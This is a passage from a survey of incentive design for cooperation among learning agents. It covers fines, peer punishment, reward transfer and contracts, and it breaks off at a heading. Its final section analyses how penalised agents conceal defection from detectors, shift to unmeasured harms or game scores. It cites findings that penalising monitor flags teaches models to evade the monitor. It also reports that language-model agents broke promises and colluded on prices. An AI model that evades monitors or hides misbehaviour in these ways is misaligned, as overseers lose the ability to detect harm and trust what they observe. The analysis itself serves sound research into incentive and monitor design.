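| Cooperates and fines cooperation | Defect and fine cooperation |
| Defects and fines cooperation | Defect and fine defection |
| Defects and fines defection | Cooperate and fine defection |

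The last reply leads back to the first row. With their payoffs and a fine of 2, the only equilibrium of a single round has each agent cooperating half the time and naming defection five-eighths of the time. The agents in the two-player tests could not see earlier moves, so reciprocal strategies cannot explain why they did better. Schmid and colleagues also found that the game has cycles and no stable equilibrium, and they suggest that the agents may have settled on cooperation because they explored less as training went on. If so, agents that kept exploring might have moved on to the next row.

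Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, close this loophole by having the environment mark violators. Their agents collect berries for a reward of 4 each, but one type of berry is poisonous. About 100 steps after an agent eats one, its reward for every later berry drops to 1. When the rules forbid the poisonous type, the other agents see an agent that eats it change colour. Any agent can hit another with a punishing beam, which reduces its own reward by 20 and the target's by 35. The punisher receives 35 in return only if the target is marked, for a net gain of 15, and the mark then disappears.

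The agents still do the enforcing, but the designer again writes the rule and identifies the violators. The rule helped the agents because a fine comes soon after they eat the berry, whereas the poison acts so slowly that they struggle to connect it with what they ate.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then added a rule against eating a harmless berry. Each fine under this rule punishes an agent that has hurt nobody and lowers the group's total reward by 20. Even so, the agents learned to punish violations and avoid forbidden berries faster and more reliably, and they did better in the middle stages of training. The researchers suggest that the extra rule gave agents more practice at punishing, because spotting and hitting a violator takes the same skills for both berries.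 They conclude that pointless rules can indirectly help a group enforce the rules that matter.

### Learning the rule from public sanctions

Vinitsky and colleagues replaced the designer's rule with one that agents inferred from whom the group punished. Every agent could see a record of all the times an agent punished another or could have but did not. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent currently sees. The agent received a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicted punishment, and a deduction, usually twice as large, for punishing when it did not. The motive to punish therefore came from a term the designer had added to the reward.

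They tested this in two games where agents had to agree on *how* to cooperate. One was a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which no apples grew if the agents cleaned both kinds equally. In the other, agents planted red, green or blue berries, and a colour grew faster the more of the field it covered. Half the agents preferred red and half green. In both games the learned norms raised the group's total reward, even after subtracting the harm from punishment. The agents punished at least as often as before, so the improvement came from whom they punished.

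Agents can also learn a bad norm. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because early chance patterns of planting and punishing reinforced themselves. The researchers also had to stop the classifier from learning after 50 million steps, because when they let it continue, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. They could not establish why. They suggest that agents still exploring at random may sometimes have punished cooperators, and that the classifier learned to recommend such punishment. Alternatively, the classifier may have lost the ability to recognise free-riding once free-riding had become rare.

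Tang and colleagues later tested a method of the same type on Coins, the two-player game from the previous section. Both agents ended up punishing every action to earn the bonus, and neither learned to collect coins. Inferring the norm from the group's own punishments does little to prevent this, because if the agents punish everything, the classifier will predict that everything deserves punishment.

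### Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation

Tang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, gives the punisher no reward for punishing. It tries to conserve reward by punishing only when punishment seems to work. Agent *i* deals with agent *j* as follows.

1. Before learning how to play, *i* trains a defection predictor. Given what *i* sees and what the other agents do, the predictor assigns a probability to each of *j*'s possible actions. Training pushes the probability towards the actions that hurt *i*'s reward most, while a second term keeps the probabilities spread out.
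2. When *j* acts, *i* looks up the probability of that action. If *j* has four possible actions, any action with a probability above one-quarter counts as a defection.
3. The severity of the defection is its probability divided by the highest probability of any action. The most harmful action therefore has a severity of 1.
4. Agent *i* divides the past into windows of equal length and counts *j*'s defections in each. A window counts as ineffective if defections did not fall from the window before, or stayed close to their earlier average, unless they were already very rare.
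5. The probability of punishing is 1 minus the share of ineffective windows. If punishment failed in three windows out of ten, *i* punishes the next defection with probability 0.7.
6. If *i* does punish, it pays the severity times the unit cost *c*, and *j* loses the severity times the unit fine δ.

In a public goods game with partial contributions, this gave a severity of 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 for two small contributions, and 0 for contributing in full.

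The theory covers the ordinary public goods game, with *n* players, a contribution of *e* and a multiplier of *r*. If every other player fines a defector in full, contributing is better than defecting by

$$\frac{er}{n} - e + (n-1)\,\delta$$

With five players, a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 3, this equals 4δ − 0.4, so any fine above 0.1 should lead to cooperation. The cost *c* does not appear because the proof charges it equally to contributors and defectors. In the experiments, fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every cost tested, up to 1.4, but a fine of 0.2 worked only when the cost was 0.4 or less. The theoretical minimum was too small in practice. Larger fines also worked better than barely sufficient ones in Cheang and colleagues' experiments with a central regulator.

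Four sequential games, starting with Coins, provided a harder test. In a snowdrift game for four agents, clearing a pile of snow gives everyone 6 and takes 4 from the one that clears it. In a stag hunt for four, catching a stag gives a shared reward of 10 and catching a hare gives 1. In a foraging game for twelve, some agents can take a forbidden berry worth 4, which permanently lowers the value of ordinary berries from 3 to 1. The table compares the group's original reward, averaged over five runs, under the full method, a version with an untrained predictor, and a version that punished every detected defection.

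| Version | Coins | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 18.96 | 439.3 |
| Untrained predictor | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 60.6 |
| Always punishes defection | 24.6 | 119.5 | 18.96 | 438.8 |

Most of the benefit comes from recognising defection. The adaptive probability made almost no difference when all the agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting and there was little to punish. It did help against opponents programmed to always defect, because it stopped the agent from giving up reward to impose useless penalties.

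The method also did better than the seven alternatives that Tang and colleagues tried. D3C, in which agents mix their rewards, came closest in the first three games but did worse than ordinary independent learning in foraging. Schmid and colleagues' scheme also did worse than independent learning in the snowdrift, stag hunt and foraging games, because the agents pursued fines and neglected the game. This is fairly direct evidence against rewarding agents for punishing others, at least in games where they have other tasks.

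However, the agents in this method learn only how to play the game, and the formula determines whether they punish. Every agent must share the loss of reward that comes with punishing, because none can leave punishment to the others. A selfish owner could still remove the punishing rule from its own agent and benefit from the penalties that others impose.

The definition of defection could also lead agents to punish cooperators, because it compares an action with *j*'s other options regardless of how much harm the action does. If all four options are nearly harmless, the predictor might give them probabilities of 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%. The first would count as a defection and receive the full severity of 1. In Tang and colleagues' tests on the public goods game and the stag hunt, the agents did spare a partner that always cooperated, but the researchers caution that they used only fairly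 simple environments.

### Why a fixed fine can stop working

Tang and colleagues chose each fine to outweigh the gain from defecting. In Coins, for instance, a coin was worth 1 and the fine was 1.1, so the fine would no longer deter defection if each coin were worth 2. The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the effect of doubling the payoffs while keeping the fine at 3.

| | Original payoffs | Doubled payoffs |
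|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with a cooperator | 3 | 6 |
| Defect against a cooperator, after the fine | 5 − 3 = 2 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Cooperate with a defector | 0 | 0 |
| Defect against a defector, after the fine | 1 − 3 = −2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The fine of 3 exceeded the original gain of 2 from defecting on a cooperator, but it is smaller than the new gain of 4. It still deters defection against a defector, so the game has become chicken, where one agent earns 7 and the other 0. The players' conflict is the same, and only the scale of the rewards has changed.

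In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a general weakness of fixed incentives between agents. Rewards can change because of shifting prices, revised specifications or worn sensors. Adding the same amount to every reward does less damage because the differences between rewards stay the same, though incentives tuned to the old reward levels may still need adjusting.

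Many learning algorithms rescale the rewards they receive to a standard size. This scales the payoff and the fine together, so a fine that is too small relative to the gain from defecting remains too small. For example, if defection earns 7 and cooperation earns 6, dividing both by two still leaves defection with the higher reward.

### DRIVE

Altmann and colleagues propose a method called DRIVE, which replaces the fixed fine with a difference between two agents' rewards.

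1. After each step, an agent checks whether the result was at least as good as it expected, counting both its reward and the estimated value of its new situation. If so, it reports its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour takes its own average reward in the current round of training, subtracts the reported reward, and sends back the difference.
3. The agent that made the report adds the lowest difference it receives to its own reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own.

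Suppose one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator. The defector reports 5, and the cooperator, whose average is 0, replies with −5. The defector's reward falls to 5 − 5 = 0, and the cooperator's rises to 0 + 5 = 5. When both agents cooperate or both defect, their rewards match their averages and nothing changes. Each agent then learns from these rewards:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
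|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 5 |
| **Defect** | 0 | 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant, and it stays dominant if the original payoffs double, because every number in this table doubles too. Altmann and colleagues prove this for multiplying the payoffs by any positive number and adding any constant, provided the change affects all agents equally.

The full swap applies only to persistent defection. A defector ends up with its victim's average reward, which is near 3 if the victim has been cooperating with a cooperator. A single defection therefore earns just under 3, about the same as cooperating, and defecting earns less only as the victim's average falls. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that one lucky or unlucky step would not cause a large transfer.

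DRIVE was tested on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Coins with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. Each condition was run 20 times, with 4,000 training rounds per run and ten episodes per round. The main comparison was with MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens with a fixed value of 1. When the rewards were left unchanged, the two methods performed similarly. DRIVE agents cooperated slightly more in Coins with four agents, and MATE agents cooperated slightly more in Harvest.

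The researchers then changed the scale of the rewards during training in four ways.

| Change to the rewards | Effect on DRIVE | Effect on MATE |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise to 5 times the original | Little | Less cooperation, except in Harvest |
| Decay to about 2% of the original | Little | Less cooperation |
| Jump to 10 times the original, then further steps up | Little | Less cooperation |
| Shrinking waves that repeatedly approach zero | Brief drops, then recovery | Less cooperation, without recovery |

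In some cases MATE did worse than agents with no incentives at all. It failed in the prisoner's dilemma because its token was worth 1, the minimum needed to make cooperation rational with the payoffs in that test. Any increase in the rewards made the token too small, and under the steady rise, the rewards had doubled by round 1,000.

The performance of LIO, in which agents learn how much to reward one another, held steady in Coins with four agents but fell in the other games. An inequity-averse baseline never did better than ordinary learners in Coins. Rescaling the rewards is unlikely to be the cause, because the inequity penalty grows with them. Altmann and colleagues used the weights of 5 and 0.05 from Hughes and colleagues' experiments, and they say that inequity aversion needs careful tuning even when rewards stay the same.

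DRIVE can also penalise cooperators. An agent that reports its reward and receives no reports in return always learns from a reward equal to its poorest neighbour's average, whatever it did to earn its own. In Harvest, an agent that takes one apple from a healthy patch beside a neighbour averaging 0.1 learns from a reward of 0.1, just as it would if it had stripped the patch. The penalty depends on the neighbour's low earnings and not on the act that caused them, although the good results in Harvest suggest that this did not prevent cooperation there.

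The method also depends on honest communication. If a neighbour falsely claimed an average of −10, a cooperator that had reported 3 would learn from −10 instead. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation. In larger groups, a defector that reports its rewards still receives a penalty if at least one neighbour replies truthfully.

A defector can avoid the penalty by not reporting. Altmann and colleagues argue that this gives it no stable advantage, since it gives up the benefits of the exchange. But in their two-player analysis, a silent defector keeps its full payoff of 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0.

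## The case for payments and binding agreements instead of penalties

A silent defector in DRIVE and an owner who switches off an agent's inequity aversion can both gain by leaving the scheme. Some researchers conclude that self-interested parties will accept only incentives they profit from. They would replace penalties with payments and binding agreements that everyone has a reason to accept.

### Why an owner might remove a penalty

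Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in work on matrix games, object that it may not be rational to add a term to an agent's reward. The term changes what the agent learns, but it isn't part of the payoff its owner receives from the game. Suppose two owners each decide whether to train their agent with a fine of 3 for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent trained with the fine cooperates, and one trained without it defects.

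If both owners keep the fine, each collects 3 units of original reward. If only one drops it, that owner collects 5 and the other collects 0. If both drop it, each collects 1. Dropping the fine is therefore each owner's dominant strategy, and the owners face the same prisoner's dilemma that the fine was meant to solve.

The objection applies to training penalties and built-in preferences, which the owner controls, but not to fines that a regulator collects from the owners themselves, provided no owner can opt out.

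### Misreporting goals to one's own agent

An owner can also change an agent's goals by giving it false information. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who enter private details, such as their costs, into software agents that then play a game repeatedly for them. The agents minimise regret, which means each does about as well in the long run as if it had always played the single action that was best against the others' actual play.

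In one of their games, two firms choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each firm's cost is 1/2 per unit. Each firm tells its agent what a unit costs, and the agents learn how much to produce. The profits below use the true cost.

| Cost each firm reports | Quantities | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 1/2 (the truth) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 0.667 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
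| Firm 1 reports 3/8, firm 2 reports 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 0.625 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Both report 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 0.600 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

When firm 1 understates its cost, its agent produces more than the true cost would justify. This lowers the price, so firm 2's agent learns to produce less, and firm 1 gains more from that cut than it loses by overproducing. Firm 2 has the same incentive to lie. Once both report a cost of 2/5, neither can gain by changing its report alone, and both earn less than if they had told the truth.

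Understating an agent's cost works like adding a bonus for production to its reward, so an owner can sometimes profit by giving an agent goals that differ from the owner's. This qualifies the objection to built-in penalties, because an owner might keep a penalty if it led the other agents to behave in ways that benefit the owner. Kolumbus and Nisan describe a small game in which both players are better off when both misreport. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, however, a penalty on one agent gains its owner nothing, because the other agent learns to defect with or without the penalty.

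### Sharing rewards

The alternative that Willis and colleagues propose is reward transfer, in which agents commit before the game to give one another part of what they earn. In the simplest version, each agent keeps a share *s* of its reward and gives the rest to the other. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used so far, each agent then receives:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
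| **Cooperate** | 3 | 5(1 − *s*) |
| **Defect** | 5*s* | 1 |

When both agents make the same choice, they exchange equal amounts and their rewards stay the same. A lone defector keeps 5*s*, and its partner receives the rest. Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 5*s* is less than 3, which means *s* is below 0.6. Against a defector, cooperating is better if 5(1 − *s*) is more than 1, which means *s* is below 0.8.

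Cooperation is therefore dominant if each agent keeps less than 60% of its reward. Between 60% and 80% the game is chicken, and above 80% it remains a prisoner's dilemma. If each agent keeps 70%, a lone defector ends up with 3.5 and its partner with 1.5, whereas a fine of 1.5 would leave the partner with 0. Even when agents share too little to make cooperation dominant, both can end up better off than with no agreement, because the reward the defector loses goes to its partner.

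Owners also have a reason to sign, provided the agreement takes effect only if both do. With *s* at 0.5, an owner who signs gets 3 instead of 1 if the other also signs, and loses nothing if the other refuses. Once both have signed, each receives half of the total reward, which is highest when both agents cooperate, so neither owner can gain by misleading its agent.

### How much agents must share

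Willis and colleagues define the symmetrical self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation stays dominant. At exactly that share, an agent may be indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The higher the level, the smaller the stake agents need in one another's rewards to cooperate. The level is 0.6 for the prisoner's dilemma above and two-thirds for the chicken and stag hunt payoffs given earlier.

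With *n* agents, each divides what it gives away equally among the others and receives

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

If *s* is 1/*n*, every agent receives the group's average reward. Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma so that cooperating always raises the group's total reward, which makes cooperation dominant when *s* is 1/*n*. The level therefore cannot fall below 1/*n*.

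Equal shares can be wasteful because an agent may give reward to others whose choices hardly affect it. The *general* self-interest level allows for different shares to different partners. It is the largest share of its own reward that every agent can be guaranteed to keep while cooperation is dominant for all of them. Willis and colleagues compute it with a linear program, though in their test the running time roughly tripled with each extra player and reached 86 seconds for 17 players.

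They compared several groups using a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting earns the defector 1 and cooperating gives 3 to the other player. With two players, the level is 0.75. In larger groups, it depends on who benefits from whose cooperation. The table shows the levels their method gives for ten players and for very large groups.

| Who benefits when an agent cooperates | Share kept with equal giving, 10 players | Share kept with targeted giving, 10 players | Share kept with targeted giving, very large group |
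|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour in a ring | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Everyone in a ring, nearer players more | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Everyone equally | 0.25 | 0.25 | Close to 0 |
| A central player, whose own cooperation benefits all the others | 0.25 | 0.25 | Close to 0 |

In the first ring, each agent needs to pay only the one neighbour whose cooperation helps it, however large the group is. If an agent's cooperation benefits all the others equally, each of them gains very little from it and can offer little in return. The agents must then share nearly everything to make cooperation dominant. If there is a central player, it has to give all the others a reason to cooperate, which leaves it with little for itself in a large group.

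In a Markov game, the level has to be found by training agents. In 2025 experiments, Willis and colleagues first trained seven agents without reward sharing, then lowered *s* in steps as training continued. They looked for the largest *s* at which the group's total reward was not significantly worse than the best they had measured.

The estimate was between 0.29 and 0.33 for Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup. In Harvest, the average total was 295 when agents kept 33% of their reward and 540 when they kept 29%. At 29%, each agent gives about 12% of its reward to each of the six others. In a recorded Cleanup run, one agent came to clean full-time and ate no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others collected.

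These estimates come from five training runs per game, and even the better Harvest groups collected less than a single agent trained alone. The researchers imposed the sharing, so the experiments show how agents learn under an agreement but not whether they would accept it.

Willis and colleagues concede that some players would have reason to refuse a binding agreement. In the game of chicken, a driver who expects the other to give way can earn 4 by driving on, but only 3 under an agreement that makes both give way.

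The division of the gains can also cause disputes. In one of their examples, one player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are three times the other's, so mutual defection gives them 3 and 1. A contract that makes cooperation dominant leaves each with 6. The first player's reward doubles while the second's rises sixfold, so the first could reasonably ask for more.

### What an outsider would have to pay

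Two older measures describe how much outside reward is needed to secure a good outcome. Krzysztof Apt and Guido Schäfer proposed one of them, the selfishness level, in 2014. Every player receives a bonus equal to a fraction α of the group's total reward, and the selfishness level is the smallest α that makes the best outcome for the group a Nash equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma used here, cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 3 + 6α, and defecting against one is worth 5 + 5α. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when α reaches 2. At this value, a player's reward plus its bonus is exactly five times what it would receive by keeping 60% of its own reward and getting 40% of its partner's. The two measures therefore describe the same gap between individual and group interests in this game. But the bonus would add 12 units to each player's reward when both cooperate, and Willis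 and colleagues object that the selfishness level leaves the source of this extra reward unspecified.

K-implementation, proposed by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz, is the cost to a third party of making a chosen outcome dominant. This cost can be zero. Suppose the third party promises 1.5 to anyone who hunts stag while the other player hunts hare. If the other player hunts hare, hunting stag is now worth 1.5 and hunting hare is worth 1, so stag is the best response to either choice. Both players hunt stag, and the third party pays nothing.

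Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, note that this works because the promised payments apply only to outcomes that then do not occur. Inducing cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma costs more, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium without payments. The third party has to pay each player slightly more than 2 for cooperating when the other does. The total is slightly more than the 4 that the players together gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so the third party needs some interest of its own in the result.

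### From gifts to contracts

Agents can also pay one another during the game. In 2020 Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup gave agents in a commons problem an extra action that gives reward to another agent, and in 2021 Woodrow Wang and colleagues tried gifting in coordination games. An ordinary independent learner that makes a gift loses reward at once and benefits only later, which is also the drawback of fines that reduce the punisher's own reward.

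Jiachen Yang and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with LIO, which Altmann and colleagues later compared with DRIVE. An agent using LIO learns what to pay others by considering how a payment changes what they learn and how their new behaviour affects its own reward. Willis and colleagues find payments for individual actions burdensome because a strategy has to specify them for every combination of actions in every state. Giving others a share of future rewards, by contrast, requires only one decision before the game starts.

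Players can also promise payments in advance. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma commits to pay the other 2.5 for cooperating, cooperation becomes dominant, as it would under a fine of 2.5 for defecting. The payments cancel out when both cooperate, so each still receives 3.

However, Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that players who are free to promise anything may use promises against each other. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of chicken, and the payoffs used here give the same result. One driver promises to pay the other 2 whenever the first driver gives way. If the other driver gives way, the first driver now gets 1 for giving way and 4 for driving on. If the other drives on, the first gets −1 for giving way and 0 for driving on. The first driver will therefore drive on, and the other's best response is to give way. The first driver gets 4 and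 never has to make the promised payment.

Geffner and colleagues propose that players make binding promises in small steps, with a cap on how much each can add per round. In their example, two players each choose A or B. If both choose A they get nothing, if they differ each loses 2, and if both choose B the first gains 10 and the second loses 3. The only equilibrium is for both to choose A. In each of six rounds, the first player promises the second 1 more unit if both choose B, which brings their payoffs for that outcome to 4 and 3. If either player departs from the plan, the other ends the negotiation and both choose A. The cap guarantees that no single round of promises can stop "both A" from being an equilibrium, so the threat to end the negotiation remains credible.

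Geffner and colleagues prove that, except in some degenerate cases, this procedure can support any division of the largest possible total payoff that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium. The proof shows that suitable strategies exist, but they acknowledge that it does not guarantee players will settle on them.

A formal contract also requires the parties to accept the payments before they take effect. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) added such contracts to Markov games between reinforcement learning agents. They proved that if agents observe the full state and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward. (An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the strategies remain best responses from every point in the game onwards.) They also found practical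 problems in learning with contracts and designed a training method, MOCA, to deal with them.

### Contracts between language model agents

Recent experiments have language models write the contracts. The models follow prompts and do not update their policies through reward, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learners. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. Every model proposed a contract with payments that depended on the players' actions. The players then voted on the proposals, decided whether to accept the winning contract and played the game.

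On a scale where 0 is the reward when everyone defects and 1 is the reward when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 without help and 0.80 with contracts. When the same players met repeatedly without contracts, they averaged 0.59. The researchers then simulated owners who gradually switched to whichever models earned the most, and the average with contracts rose to almost 1. This is some evidence against the worry that selfish owners would abandon cooperation.

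However, contracts did not remove the bad equilibrium, because rejecting any contract and defecting is still a best response if everyone expects the others to do the same. Tewolde and colleagues add that some forms of contract rule out inefficient equilibria, but that these can divide the gains very unequally.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) used a longer task, in which two copies of a model cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. Entering a square uses up a chip of its colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so many routes require help. Players can promise to supply chips for each other's moves, but without a contract they can break these promises. The six models tested failed to keep 32% of them on average, ranging from 1% for the most reliable to 94% for the least.

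The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before moving. In one version, a program recorded which squares each player would pay for and transferred the chips automatically. In another, a separate language model reread the negotiation at each turn and judged whether the contract covered the move. The table shows how often both players reached the goal on boards where each needed the other's help.

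| Agreement | Both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Non-binding promises only | 61% |
| Contract in natural language | 46% |
| Contract as a program | 79% |

Contracts written as programs also raised joint reward across all boards from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The natural-language contracts promised about as many squares, but players with one made fewer of the further trades they needed, often because they thought the contract was enough. Most models played each board only once per condition.

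The results give less support to the idea that self-interested agents sign only contracts that benefit them. On boards where one player could reach the goal alone, program contracts raised the dependent player's reward by 68% but did not significantly change the other player's. Across the whole experiment, the models still accepted contracts 86% of the time. They may have agreed because they were poor at judging or negotiating terms. If so, more capable agents might refuse the same contracts or demand more for signing.

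### Enforcing the agreement

All these schemes require agents to keep their agreements. Suppose two agents in the prisoner's dilemma agree to share their rewards equally, and one defects while the other cooperates. The defector has earned 5 and owes 2.5. If it can refuse to pay, it keeps all 5, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. A penalty for breach would have to exceed 2.5 to make paying worthwhile, or 5 if only half of breaches are detected.

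The contract therefore still involves a penalty. It differs from a fine for defecting because the parties agree to it in advance, and whoever enforces it only needs to check whether they paid what they owed. Like inequity aversion, this approach avoids having to define defection but requires knowing what each agent earned.

Willis and colleagues list several possible ways to enforce payments without choosing one. Reputation may be enough for some parties, but Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to protect. Courts can enforce contracts between people or companies. A smart contract, which is a program that carries out the agreed payment automatically, makes refusal impossible as long as the payer has the funds. Wyse and colleagues' program contracts worked this way, but they still needed a penalty for players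 that could not pay. A player that owed a chip and had none left immediately received a score of 0.

Agents could instead bind themselves to actions. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that contracts with payments change agents' incentives directly, which may not be feasible in practice. Its agents learn to make voluntary commitments without transferring any reward. This avoids the question of who pays whom, but something must still prevent an agent from breaking its commitment once the others have acted on theirs.

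## Whether agents answer a penalty by complying or by avoiding it

Fines, peer sanctions and contracts all deduct reward when someone or a program detects a violation. The deduction depends on what the detector measures, which may differ from the harm the designer wants to prevent. A self-interested agent can therefore raise its shaped reward by behaving as the designer intended or by escaping the deduction in a way that gives up less reward. Researchers have seen learning agents do both. They disagree about which response a designer should expect, and the answer depends largely on what else the agent could do and how much reward it would give up by doing so.

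### The options open to a penalised agent

Suppose defecting earns an agent *g* more than complying, and the detector catches open defection with probability *q* and deducts a fine *p*. Assume that it never accuses a compliant agent, since false accusations would make complying less attractive. The agent may have four ways to avoid the fine:

- It can conceal the defection at a cost *k*, which lowers the probability of detection to *q′*.
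- It can switch to another harmful act, which the detector does not measure and which earns *h* more than complying.
- It can spend *m* to make others bear a share *s* of its fines.
- It can stop acting, which earns nothing and risks nothing. Complying earns *v*.

| Response | Reward compared with complying | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | Every other row is below 0 |
| Defect openly | *g* − *pq* | *pq* is below *g* |
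| Conceal | *g* − *k* − *pq′* | *k* + *pq′* is below both *g* and *pq* |
| Switch to an unmeasured harm | *h* | *h* is above both 0 and *g* − *pq* |
| Move the fine to others | *g* − *m* − (1 − *s*)*pq* | *m* + (1 − *s*)*pq* is below both *g* and *pq* |
| Stop acting | −*v* | Complying and open defection both earn less than 0 |

The last column compares each way of avoiding the fine with complying and with open defection. If several of them yield more than both, the best response is the one with the highest reward. Raising the fine lowers the reward for open defection faster than the reward for concealment, and has no effect on *h*. No fine can deter a harmful act that the detector does not measure.

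### Concealment in the prisoner's dilemma

In this example, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used so far, and its partner always cooperates. The detector catches open defection with probability 0.8. Concealing the defection reduces that probability to 0.2 but also lowers the agent's payoff by 1. With a fine of *p*, the expected payoff is 5 − 0.8*p* for open defection, 4 − 0.2*p* for concealed defection and 3 for cooperation.

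| Fine | Defect openly | Defect and conceal | Cooperate | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3 | Defect openly |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3 | Defect and conceal |
| 6 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 3 | Cooperate |

The agent does best by defecting openly when the fine is below about 1.67, by concealing its defection when the fine is between about 1.67 and 5, and by cooperating when the fine is above 5. If it could not conceal defection, any fine above 2.5 would be enough to make cooperation its best choice.

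Suppose a designer who has overlooked concealment sets the fine at 3. The agent still defects in every round, as it would without a fine, but the detector now flags 20% of rounds instead of 80%. If the designer looked only at the flags, they would wrongly conclude that the fine had prevented three-quarters of the defections. The fine also reduces what the pair collects, because the partner still gets 0 and the agent now spends 1 per round on hiding.

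Adjusting the fine automatically solves this only if the limit on flagged rounds is strict. Suppose the designer uses the Lagrangian method described earlier and sets the limit at 25% of rounds. The fine rises until it passes 1.67, when the agent starts to conceal its defections and the share of flagged rounds drops to 20%. The fine then falls and hovers around 1.67 while the agent defects in every round. With a limit of zero, the fine would keep rising until it passed 5 and the agent cooperated, provided the detector never flagged cooperation.

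Concealment pays for fines between *k*/(*q* − *q′*) and (*g* − *k*)/*q′*. That range disappears when

$$k \ge g\left(1-\frac{q'}{q}\right)$$

which is 1.5 here. Instead of doubling the fine, the designer could raise the cost of concealment from 1 to 1.5, or improve the detection of concealed defection from 0.2 to 0.4. With either change, a fine just above 2.5 is enough again. If the detector could never catch a concealed defection, no fine would be enough at the original cost of 1.

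An agent's best response also depends on what its partner does. Against a defector, concealed defection earns −0.2*p* and cooperation earns 0, so concealment is never the better choice. If both players can conceal, a fine between 1.67 and 5 turns the game into chicken, in which one player defects in secret and the other cooperates.

A learner also has to discover concealment by trying it. At a fine of 3, an agent that never tries concealment will learn to cooperate and earn 3, although concealment would earn 3.4. Training can lead an agent to discover it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that penalising what a monitor flags can teach a model to avoid the flag.

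### Raising the score without reducing the harm

An agent can also fake evidence of good behaviour. *InvestESG* (Hou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a mixed-motive game in which companies decide each year how much of their capital to spend on cutting emissions. Every company benefits when climate risk falls, but each pays for its own emissions cuts. Each company receives an environmental, social and governance (ESG) score, and a low score acts as a penalty because some investors prefer companies with high scores.

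Companies can also spend money on greenwashing, which improves the score without reducing emissions. If *u* is the share of capital spent on real cuts and *z* the share spent on greenwashing, the score is

$$\text{score} = u + \beta z, \qquad \beta > 1$$

When β is 2, greenwashing raises a company's score by a given amount for half the cost of cutting emissions. A company that cuts emissions only to raise its score would do better to greenwash.

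Hou and colleagues compared what a company earns by cutting emissions with what it earns by not cutting, for different numbers of other companies cutting theirs. When investors cared only about profit, not cutting always paid more. When all three investors cared overwhelmingly about the score, cutting always paid more, so the social dilemma disappeared, but it returned when companies could greenwash.

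These comparisons assign the companies' behaviour, so they show that companies have an incentive to avoid the penalty, but not that learners will act on it. In their training experiments, Hou and colleagues found that companies cut emissions more when enough investors cared about the score. Giving companies more information about climate risk also led to more cuts, even without such investors. This information may be harder to game than a score because it shows companies how the harm affects their own profits.

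### Harms outside the measure

Harvest offers a simple example of an unmeasured harm. Suppose a designer penalizes any agent that takes the last apple in a patch, because an empty patch never regrows. An agent can avoid the penalty by taking every apple but one. The patch survives, but it produces very little for a long time because apples regrow very slowly when only one is left.

A flat fine has a similar gap, because it gives an agent that already breaks the rule no reason to limit the damage. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes Harrington's economic model of a cartel, a group of sellers that agree to keep prices high. In that model, fixed fines alone do not change the price the cartel finally settles on. Damages that grow with the overcharge lower that price, and lower it further when detection is more likely.

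### How agents gamed an income tax

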